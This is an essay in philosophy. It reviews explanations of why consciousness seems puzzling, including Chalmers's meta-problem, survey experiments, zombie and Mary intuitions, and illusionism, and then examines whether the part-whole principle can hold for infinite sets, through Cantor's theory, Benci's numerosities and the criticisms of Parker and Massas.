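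The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* that a particular way of processing sensory input would leave creatures puzzled about consciousness even if they lived in a purely physical world.

These accounts have an advantage over Graziano's because they suggest why sensory experience is more puzzling than belief. An object can still look red to someone who doubts that it is red, but a person who comes to doubt that Paris is in France has no similar inner appearance left over. It is less clear why being sure of an appearance should make it seem non-physical. A driver who suspects that the speedometer is broken can be certain that it reads 60 without finding the reading strange.

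Color raises another difficulty. Vision presents the redness of a tomato as a simple quality on its surface, probably because this is an efficient way to mark which objects are alike. Most people can accept that physicists find no such quality there, but they have far more trouble accepting that nobody really feels pain. If the brain misrepresents its own states in the same way it misrepresents surfaces, the two claims should be about equally easy to accept. The philosopher François Kammerer has raised this objection, which Chalmers calls the *resistance problem*.

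### Dualism as the starting point

Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, offers a simpler diagnosis, that people are puzzled because they already think of the mind and the brain as two different things. He points out that they usually ask how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness. That phrase suits fire and smoke, which are different things, but not H₂O and water, which are the same thing. Someone who really thought of pain as brain activity would not ask how one produces the other.

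Papineau contrasts this with a more technical explanation he would have expected from Chalmers, that people are puzzled because they cannot deduce facts about experience from physical facts. Many other facts also seem impossible to deduce from physics, but they don't cause the same puzzlement. Professional philosophers can't agree on whether experience is special in this respect, so ordinary people are unlikely to be responding to such a difference.

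This explanation seems right about ordinary people, but it leaves open why they are drawn to dualism. Papineau accepts this and thinks several causes may contribute. Graziano's simplified model could be one of them, and Clark's mid-level states another. If Papineau is right, people who are not puzzled by consciousness should have little inclination to dualism. But if the cause is a model that every normal brain contains, it is harder to see why such people exist.

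### Whether most people see a problem

Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that problem intuitions are widespread, and says he would welcome research on whether they are. Díaz tested this assumption in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* by comparing pain with water. In the first study, 58 people recruited online read that every pain involves activity in a certain brain region, and that every sample of water consists of H₂O. They then rated their agreement with two statements about pain and two about water on a scale from 1 to 6.

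| Statement | Pain and brain activity | Water and H₂O |
|---|---|---|
| The one fully explains the properties of the other | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| The one is just the other | 4.33 | 4.59 |

Neither difference between pain and water was statistically significant. Of the participants, 81% agreed at least slightly that brain activity fully explains pain, and 79% that the feeling of pain is just brain activity.

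The story might have pushed people towards agreeing, since it said that the location of the activity determines whether a pain throbs or stabs. So in a second study, some of the 64 participants read no story. The amount of information made no significant difference, and the proportions who agreed were nearly the same as before (81% and 77%). But this time agreement was higher for water than for pain. After four studies, Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread and that, where they occur, their causes are unrelated to the nature of consciousness.

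These results are evidence against the idea that nearly everyone *believes* consciousness is non-physical. They are weaker evidence about how consciousness seems to people. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal, and similarly, a person who has absorbed some neuroscience may agree that pain is just brain activity although it doesn't seem so. Asking for quick answers, as Kelemen did when testing scientists on explanations by purpose, would be a better test of how consciousness seems.

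Another doubt is whether people outside philosophy have the relevant concept. In a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, philosophers mostly denied that a robot could see red or feel pain. Other people also tended to deny that it could feel pain, but generally agreed that it could see red. Perhaps they do not group seeing red and feeling pain together as experiences. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the study across cultures and reached the same conclusion, that the philosophers' concept is not widespread. Chalmers replies that "see" is ambiguous, and that a robot can see red in the sense of detecting red things, which doesn't imply that it has an experience.

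### What the word "zombie" adds

The zombie case may owe some of its appeal to its name. Film zombies shamble about and seem to have no inner life. A philosopher's zombie behaves like everyone else, so readers have to set most of that image aside. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma tested the hypothesis that the stereotype still influences judgments after the context has ruled it out. They described the same creature as either a "zombie" or a "duplicate", and people's judgments differed in the way the hypothesis predicts.

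The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so a judgment that depends on the author's choice of word is not simply a response to the case. Fischer and Sytsma infer that the hard problem looks insoluble only because of philosophical arguments that rely on faulty intuitions. The effect of the word "zombie" is not enough to support that conclusion, because Mary's story and the familiar thought that one person's red might look like another person's green don't involve zombies.

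### Experiments on Mary

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks Mary's case also depends on a bias, though a different one. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) draws on evidence that people tacitly treat the mind as separate from the body, a tendency psychologists call *intuitive dualism*. Researchers have found signs of it in children and adults, including members of small-scale societies. For example, when asked which traits would survive death, people tend to choose psychological ones, most of all knowledge and beliefs.

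Seeing seems more bodily than knowing because people see with their eyes. Berent combines this with another bias, the belief that a living thing has an inner essence located in its body. She predicts that Mary's first sight of red will seem to transform her because, unlike her book learning, it seems bodily. Berent argues that if people instead sensed that experience is non-physical, they should see it as less bodily than Mary's earlier knowledge.

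In one experiment, with 57 people in the analysis, some read about Mary and others read about Susan, a gifted painter of roses who takes a crash course in the science of color. Participants rated how transformative the new experience was and whether it would show up in a brain scan. On average, they thought that Mary's experience was transformative and would show up in a scan, but did not think either was true of Susan's new knowledge.

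A further experiment, with 29 people, compared two ways Mary might first encounter a red rose. In one she sees it clearly, and in the other it flashes by too quickly for her to notice, although her brain registers it. Participants judged only the conscious sighting to be transformative and likely to show up in the scan. The more transformative they found it, the more likely they thought it was to show up (a correlation of 0.51). In another experiment, people with stronger dualist leanings found Mary's experience more transformative.

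The weak point in Berent's argument is its reliance on answers about brain scans. Chalmers thinks that experience is not physical, but he still expects every experience to go with some brain activity, as does anyone who thinks that a soul acts through the brain. These people would expect Mary's scan to change, so they would give the answers that Berent counts against them. She points out that answers about brain scans fit with answers to other questions, such as whether a copy of a person's body would share a trait, which gives her argument a little support. Another problem is that her participants judged whether the experience was transformative, whereas Jackson's argument is about whether Mary learns a *fact*. A first parachute jump may transform someone without teaching them anything that physics leaves out.

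Berent (2024) adds in *Consciousness isn't "hard"* that consciousness seems separate from the body when people think about zombies but bodily when they think about Mary. She concludes that such intuitions "cannot be trusted to reflect ontology" (what really exists). If the two intuitions conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. Berent accepts that her experiments can't show what consciousness is.

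*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) is more optimistic about people's intuitions. It argues that many findings that seem to discredit them result from crude measures of consciousness, which overlook partial awareness. This argument mainly supports intuitions about *when* people are aware, and gives little support to the intuition that awareness is not physical.

### Who "we" are

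Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, asks whom Chalmers means when he writes that "we" think there is a problem of consciousness. Most proposed explanations of why people think so appeal to basic features of perception and introspection that all normal brains share. The better such a feature explains why some people are puzzled, the harder it is to explain why others aren't, since unpuzzled people are unlikely to have radically different brains. Irvine suggests looking at things that vary more between people, such as styles of thinking, values and academic commitments. These could still be stable enough to keep one person puzzled for life.

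People also differ in how seriously they take an intuition. Two philosophers may both think zombies seem possible, but one may give that intuition much more weight than the other. Explaining why zombies seem possible would not by itself explain this difference.

The variation in intuitions about consciousness is awkward for *realists*, who hold that consciousness exists and would like it to be a cause of those intuitions. If consciousness is their main cause, it is hard to explain why some conscious people lack them. A mixed explanation seems plausible. Shared machinery might give everyone a slight inclination to dualism, which education then strengthens in some people and suppresses in others. Irvine allows for a middle position of this kind but says somebody still has to work it out.

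### Turning the explanation into a debunking argument

Suppose psychologists do find a full, topic-neutral explanation. Chalmers sets out how an illusionist might use it:

1. A correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The argument depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain why people believe there is a table in the room by mentioning only particles, and the belief would still be well founded, because the particles make up the table. An explanation of beliefs about consciousness might also leave out the word "consciousness" while describing processes that consciousness carries out, or that are consciousness. Balog takes the second view. She argues that an explanation in ordinary terms has to mention acquaintance, which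 makes the first premise false. An explanation in neural terms doesn't have to mention it, but then the second premise is false, because the neural processes may themselves be the experiences.

The argument is a bigger problem for those who think zombies are possible. A zombie has the same brain as the person it duplicates, so it says "I am conscious" just as sincerely and may publish the same papers about the hard problem. These reports would occur whether or not there was any experience, so the ratio that measures their value as evidence would be 1, meaning they would not be evidence of experience. Chalmers admits to some discomfort about this. Even if people's beliefs about consciousness are justified, their intuitions seem to be correct only by luck. Showing that only consciousness could play the role it does in producing the intuitions would remove the coincidence, but then it is hard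 to see how a zombie could have them.

### Two responses, and where they part

Illusionists accept the argument and go further. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) argues that once psychologists have explained all the intuitions, nothing remains to be explained, and anyone who still believed in consciousness would need an extravagant metaphysics to justify that belief. Daniel Dennett likewise expected both problems to "evaporate" once scientists could answer what he called the hard question, which was what happens next when something becomes conscious.

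Chalmers, though not an illusionist, rejects the common objection that illusionism refutes itself because an illusion is itself an experience. People tend to judge, wrongly, that they see the whole scene before them in sharp detail. Their error is a false judgment, not an extra experience of detail. An illusionist can likewise say that every apparent experience is a false judgment that one is having that experience.

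Chalmers argues that illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if illusionism were true. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts Chalmers would find it obvious that people feel pain. He agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious.

The two sides therefore disagree about the second premise of the debunking argument, which assumes that a belief about experience gets its support from whatever caused it, as Ann's belief in the bird does. Realists like Chalmers think that a person's direct acquaintance with their pain also supports their belief that they are in pain. Illusionists regard this supposed acquaintance as one more intuition to explain. Even Joseph Levine, who argues in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that acquaintance is the key to the meta-problem, says it is unclear how acquaintance with what experiences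 present can supply data for a theory of experience.

Acquaintance would in any case establish less than the thought experiments are meant to show. A person with a burned hand may know beyond doubt that it hurts, but it does not follow that they know the pain is not a brain process, or that a physical duplicate could have the burn without the pain. Papineau's view depends on distinguishing these claims. He thinks that experiences exist and are physical, and that it is up to psychologists to explain why they mistakenly seem non-physical. Chalmers objects that this leaves the hard problem unsolved, since we can still ask why a brain process should feel like anything. Papineau answers that the question troubles only someone who already thinks of the process and the feeling as two things. That answer may not remove the puzzlement, but it means that a psychological explanation could undermine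 the claim about duplicates without casting doubt on the existence of pain.

### What a solution would have to predict

Ben White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that solving the meta-problem would decide between realism and illusionism. Each can explain why people say what they do about consciousness, and White thinks we can't tell which explanation is right without first taking a side on the hard problem. He may well be right, but we can compare the proposed mechanisms without taking a side, because they should lead to different patterns of puzzlement.

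An adequate account would predict that pain puzzles people more than belief does, and that people give up the idea that surfaces are colored more easily than the idea that they themselves have feelings. It would also predict who is not puzzled. If Graziano is right, a change in the brain's model of attention should change what people say about awareness, even when attention itself works normally. If Clark and his colleagues are right, puzzlement should require the ability to distinguish how things look from how they are, so children who can't yet do this should not be puzzled.

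Another test is to build the mechanism. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program, based partly on Chalmers's earlier ideas, that produced statements with some of the structure of human reports about experience. Hardly anyone would call the program conscious. Its statements were much cruder than what people say, so the program shows only that the approach is workable.

If consciousness is real and people's judgments reflect it, then whatever produces consciousness should also help to produce their puzzlement about it. Chalmers applies this test to *integrated information theory*, on which a system is conscious to the extent that its parts combine information in a certain way. According to the theory, a computer simulation of a person could have no integrated information, and so no experience. Yet the simulation would say everything the person says, including that consciousness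 is hard to explain. Integrated information therefore seems to contribute nothing to the puzzlement, and Chalmers takes this as some reason to doubt that it is the basis of consciousness.

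## Is the whole always greater than the part?

It is hard to tell what the psychological explanations of the zombie intuition leave out, because there is no proof either way about zombies. Euclid's principle that a whole is greater than its part is easier to assess, because mathematicians can prove what follows from it. In the late nineteenth century they began to give it up for infinite collections. A few have since shown how to keep it, and what must be given up instead.

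### Galileo's puzzle

It seems that there must be fewer even numbers than whole numbers, since every even number is a whole number and 1, 3, 5 and so on are left over. But each whole number also has a partner among the even numbers, namely its double:

| Whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | … |

No number in either row lacks a partner, so it also seems that there are equally many. Galileo gave the puzzle its classic form in 1638, using square numbers instead of even ones. Two principles produce it:

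- **Part-whole:** if *B* contains everything in *A* and something more, *A* is smaller than *B*.
- **Pairing:** two collections have the same size exactly when their members pair off with none left over.

For finite collections, the whole is always greater than the part, and two collections are the same size exactly when their members can be paired off one to one. Five cups pair off with five saucers, and if someone takes away a cup, one saucer is left over however the rest are matched. For infinite collections, the two principles conflict. The first implies that there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, but the second implies that there are just as many, because each whole number can be paired with its double. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities.

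*Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu, 2009) traces the dispute back much further. In the ninth century, Thabit ibn Qurra argued that even numbers make up half of all numbers, because one of every two consecutive numbers is even, and that multiples of three make up a third. Three centuries earlier, Philoponus had thought that nothing could be larger than infinity.

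### Where the appeal comes from

The simplest explanation is that people learn the part-whole principle from finite collections, the only kind they ever handle, and then apply it too widely. Galileo similarly blames difficulties with the infinite on people who discuss it by "assigning to it those properties which we give to the finite and limited", in a passage quoted by Massas (2024) in *A New Way Out of Galileo's Paradox*. *Bolzano's Infinite Quantities* (2017) quotes Guillermina Waldegg, who studied how students compare infinite sets and thought the part-whole criterion more intuitive because it is closer to concrete experience.

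This explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to the pairing principle. People also learn from objects like cups and saucers that matched collections are equal in number, and nobody has ever finished matching two infinite collections. The explanation therefore gives no reason to drop one principle rather than the other.

### Cantor's choice and Gödel's defense

Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, kept the pairing principle. On his theory the even numbers, the squares and the whole numbers all have the same size, and a part can be as large as the whole but never larger. Cantor also proved that the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, cannot be paired off with the whole numbers, so some infinite collections are larger than others. He granted that the whole numbers have "more reality" than the even numbers, since they also include the odd ones, but he regarded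 this as separate from their number.

In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel argued that there was hardly any alternative. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of objects in a collection stays the same if their properties or arrangement change.
2. If two collections pair off, we could in principle change each object in one until it was exactly like its partner in the other.
3. The two collections would then be indistinguishable, so they would have the same number of members.
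4. By the first step, they had the same number before the change.

Imagine an endless row of balls numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another numbered 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone repaints the second row, halving every number, so that 2 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. The second row now looks exactly like the first, although nobody has added a ball.

Gödel's argument supports only half of the pairing principle, the claim that collections which pair off are equal in number. This is the disputed half, since the main rival theory accepts that equal collections pair off. Parker, in *Set Size and the Part-Whole Principle*, calls the argument an intuition pump. It is appealing, but so is the idea that a collection must be larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. Mancosu thinks that Gödel's first step already contains Cantor's answer. The step is acceptable for finite collections,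 but someone who counts infinite collections in a way that depends on how their members are grouped has no reason to accept it.

The *neologicists*, philosophers who want to base arithmetic on logic and conceptual truths, hold that the pairing principle is self-evident to anyone who grasps the concept of number. Massas points out that this view is hard to maintain if people can legitimately extend the concept to infinite collections in a way that breaks the principle.

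### A way of counting that keeps part-whole

The mathematician Vieri Benci proposed such an extension in 1995 and developed it with Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti. They call the resulting sizes *numerosities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* describes the method as counting by groups. For sets of whole numbers, this means moving along the number line and recording how many members have appeared so far.

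| Members found up to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | stays at 3 |
| All whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
| Even numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | … |
| Odd numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | … |

A finite set's row settles at its ordinary size. An infinite set's row never settles, but we can compare it with another row. For example, the whole numbers' row is ahead of the even numbers' row at every position. More generally, if *B* contains all of *A* and something more, *B*'s row moves ahead at the first extra member and stays ahead, so the whole is always greater than the part for these sizes.

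The rows for even and odd numbers are harder to compare, because they are equal at every even position, while the row for odd numbers is one higher at every odd position. To decide such cases, the theory uses an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which sets of positions count as "large". For any set of positions, either it or the set of all remaining positions counts as large, but not both. A set that omits only finitely many positions counts as large, and so does the overlap of two large sets. The theory accepts whichever comparison holds at a large set of positions.

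Benci (2025), in *Numbers and numerosities*, sets out rules that the sizes obey. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Joining two collections with no members in common adds their sizes.
- Forming every pair that takes one member from each collection multiplies their sizes.
- *A* is no larger than *B* exactly when *A* is the same size as *B* or some part of *B*.
- A whole is greater than any of its proper parts.

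These rules give infinite sizes much of the arithmetic of ordinary numbers, including subtraction. In Cantor's theory, taking the even numbers away from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while taking away every number above ten leaves only ten numbers. Both cases subtract the same infinite size from itself, so the subtraction has no single answer. With numerosities, subtraction has exactly one answer because the part-whole principle rules out any other.

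If α is the size of the set of positive whole numbers, the sizes of the sets of even and odd numbers add up to α. If the ultrafilter counts the even positions as large, there are equally many even and odd numbers, so there are α/2 even numbers. If it counts the odd positions as large, there is one more odd number than even, so there are (α − 1)/2 even numbers. The rules allow either result. Mathematicians can add the requirement that α be divisible by every positive whole number, which gives α/2 for the even numbers and α/3 for the multiples of three, as ibn Qurra would have wished. But that is a further choice, and so is whether to start from 0, which is even and would add one to the total.

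Nobody can write down such an ultrafilter explicitly. Benci and Di Nasso need a special kind, and according to Mancosu, the usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether it exists. Assuming it exists leads to no contradiction, though, provided those axioms are consistent.

The approach extends well beyond whole numbers. *An Euclidean Measure of Size for Mathematical Universes* (Benci, Di Nasso and Forti, 2007) reports that we can consistently assume every set in "classical" mathematics has a size, with these sizes obeying all five of Euclid's common notions. For sets in general, however, the sizes depend on how their members are labeled, and *An Aristotelian notion of size* (Benci, Di Nasso and Forti, 2006) leaves open whether any labeling is the natural one.

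The part-whole principle can conflict with principles other than pairing. In one of Benci's examples, a collection contains *a*, (*a*, *a*), (*a*, *a*, *a*) and so on. Attaching one more *a* to every member should not change how many members the collection has. But the result is the original collection without its first member, so by part-whole it is smaller. Benci avoids the contradiction by leaving such collections out of the theory.

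### Whether history had to go Cantor's way

Mancosu uses these theories to argue that Cantor's approach was not inevitable, and he thinks historians have too often judged earlier writers by how close they came to it. Bernard Bolzano, who wrote a generation before Cantor, noticed that infinite sets can be paired off with parts of themselves, but he denied that this makes the whole and the part equal in size. His editor Jan Berg tried to defend his reputation by citing a letter from 1848, in which Bolzano withdrew an argument that each successive set of powers is infinitely smaller than the last. Berg took this to mean that Bolzano had eventually accepted pairing as the test of equal size. Mancosu finds that implausible for Bolzano's work on geometry.

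The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a more substantial argument in 1984. He held that it was rational to follow Cantor and not Bolzano because the part-whole principle left Bolzano unable to compare sets with different members or produce anything resembling arithmetic for infinite numbers. Mancosu replies that numerosities allow both, and obey more of the ordinary laws of arithmetic than Cantor's numbers do. Kitcher had inferred from Bolzano's failure that the principle itself was hopeless, but Fred Katz had already worked out a different part-whole theory in his 1981 doctoral thesis.

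Kitcher's other point, that Cantor's theory explains things elsewhere in mathematics, holds up better. For example, the theory shows that most real numbers solve no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, though such numbers were once thought to be curiosities. Mancosu doesn't claim that numerosities are as fruitful. He also warns against concluding that ibn Qurra and Bolzano were right all along.

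His case against inevitability is logically convincing, but it is weaker as a claim about what nineteenth-century mathematicians might have done, because the theory of numerosities relies on tools they did not have.

### Parker's objection

Parker accepts that part-whole theories are consistent and does not call them false. His complaint is that they must either say very little or make arbitrary distinctions. Take three sets:

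- 0, 2, 4, 6, …
- 1, 3, 5, 7, …
- 2, 4, 6, 8, …

Moving the first set one step along the number line gives the second, and moving the second one step gives the third. So the first should compare in size with the second just as the second compares with the third. But the first set has exactly one member more than the third, so the sets in each pair can't be equal in size. If the size fell at each step, the second set, the odd numbers, would have to differ from each of the others by less than one member. So if every pair of sets can be compared in size, a part-whole theory has to treat two identical relationships differently, and nothing about the sets indicates which relationship should get which treatment.

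Another of his examples uses only a rotation, with no ultrafilter and no comparison between odd and even. It starts with a mark on a circle, adds a second mark one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and continues forever. No two marks land on the same point, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the entire pattern by one radian moves each mark to where the next one was and leaves the first position empty. The pattern is now a proper part of what it was, so by the part-whole principle, turning it has made it smaller. This seems to count against the principle, because most people who find it obvious would probably find it just as obvious that turning something round doesn't change how many points it has.

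Massas thinks that Parker's criticism conflates two ideas: that a part is smaller than the whole, and that a set's size depends on how densely its members are spread along the number line. Ibn Qurra relied on the second idea when he said that the even numbers are half of all numbers. The first idea alone doesn't determine how the sets of even and odd numbers compare in size, because neither contains the other.

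Massas therefore proposes a theory that uses only the first idea. To compare two sets, set aside the members they share. The first is no larger than the second if it has only finitely many members left and the second has at least as many. The even numbers then have nothing left when compared with all whole numbers, so there are fewer of them. Even and odd numbers share nothing and are both infinite, so the theory gives no verdict. Massas proves that, given a few basic conditions, this is the only way to compare sets of whole numbers that preserves finite arithmetic, part-whole and the verdicts themselves when someone relabels the numbers. No theory meeting those conditions can have everything in this table:

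| | A part is always smaller | Relabeling leaves verdicts unchanged | Any two sets are comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Numerosities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Massas | Yes | Yes | No |

Massas avoids an arbitrary choice between even and odd, but largely by comparing fewer sets. Two sets are comparable on this theory only if at least one of them has just finitely many members that the other lacks. Parker could fairly count it among the very uninformative theories. *Sizes of Countable Sets* (2023) makes a different trade-off, assigning uniquely determined sizes without an ultrafilter, but it also leaves some sets incomparable.

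### Consistency and truth

Experience with finite collections may well explain why the part-whole principle appeals to people. But someone who knew only this would have had no reason to expect that the principle could give infinite numbers a well-behaved subtraction, or that keeping it would mean rotating a set could change its size. They also wouldn't have learned that the thought "there are half as many even numbers" combines two separate ideas. It took proofs to discover these things. A debunking argument based on the psychological explanation might have fairly assessed the principle's appeal as evidence, but still led people to stop investigating too soon.

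The psychological explanation cites the fact that the whole is greater than the part in finite collections. That fact also helps explain why the theory of numerosities works. The theory compares infinite sets by comparing finite counts at one position after another, and the part-whole principle holds for the sets because it holds for those counts. What people had learned about finite collections was true, and more of it carries over to infinite ones than Cantor's theory suggests.

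That does not make the principle true of infinite collections. α is even under one choice of ultrafilter and odd under another, and the two choices are equally consistent, but α cannot be both. Consistent counting systems are also fairly easy to construct. Benci describes one in which every infinite set has the same size, ∞, and another whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and "many". Numerosities are more interesting because they preserve so much of ordinary arithmetic, but this is hardly evidence that there *really* are fewer even numbers than whole numbers.

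There may be no single correct measure of size for infinite collections. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which uses a similar part-whole measure, holds that neither this measure nor Cantor's is more correct, since each represents a different aspect of the intuitive idea of size. Mancosu likewise says that the theories conflict only if both are meant to capture the same notion. On this view, people who feel drawn to both answers in Galileo's puzzle are not confused, because they are using one word for two notions that always agree for finite collections.

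The success of the part-whole principle is little reason to expect other compelling ideas to turn out as well. It is a well-known example partly because mathematicians eventually developed it into a theory. Infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus, are well known partly for the same reason. Abraham Robinson found a rigorous theory for them in the twentieth century, though Mancosu notes that the modern rules do not match some of Leibniz's own. The principle that every condition defines a set was just as compelling, but it is inconsistent. Most failed ideas are probably less famous, since nobody builds a theory on them or writes their history. If people remember five discarded intuitions, three of which were later vindicated, the success rate looks like 60%, but if they have forgotten another 95 that failed, it is 3%. To find the real rate, someone would have to list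 compelling ideas before anyone knew how they would turn out, and nobody seems to have done so.
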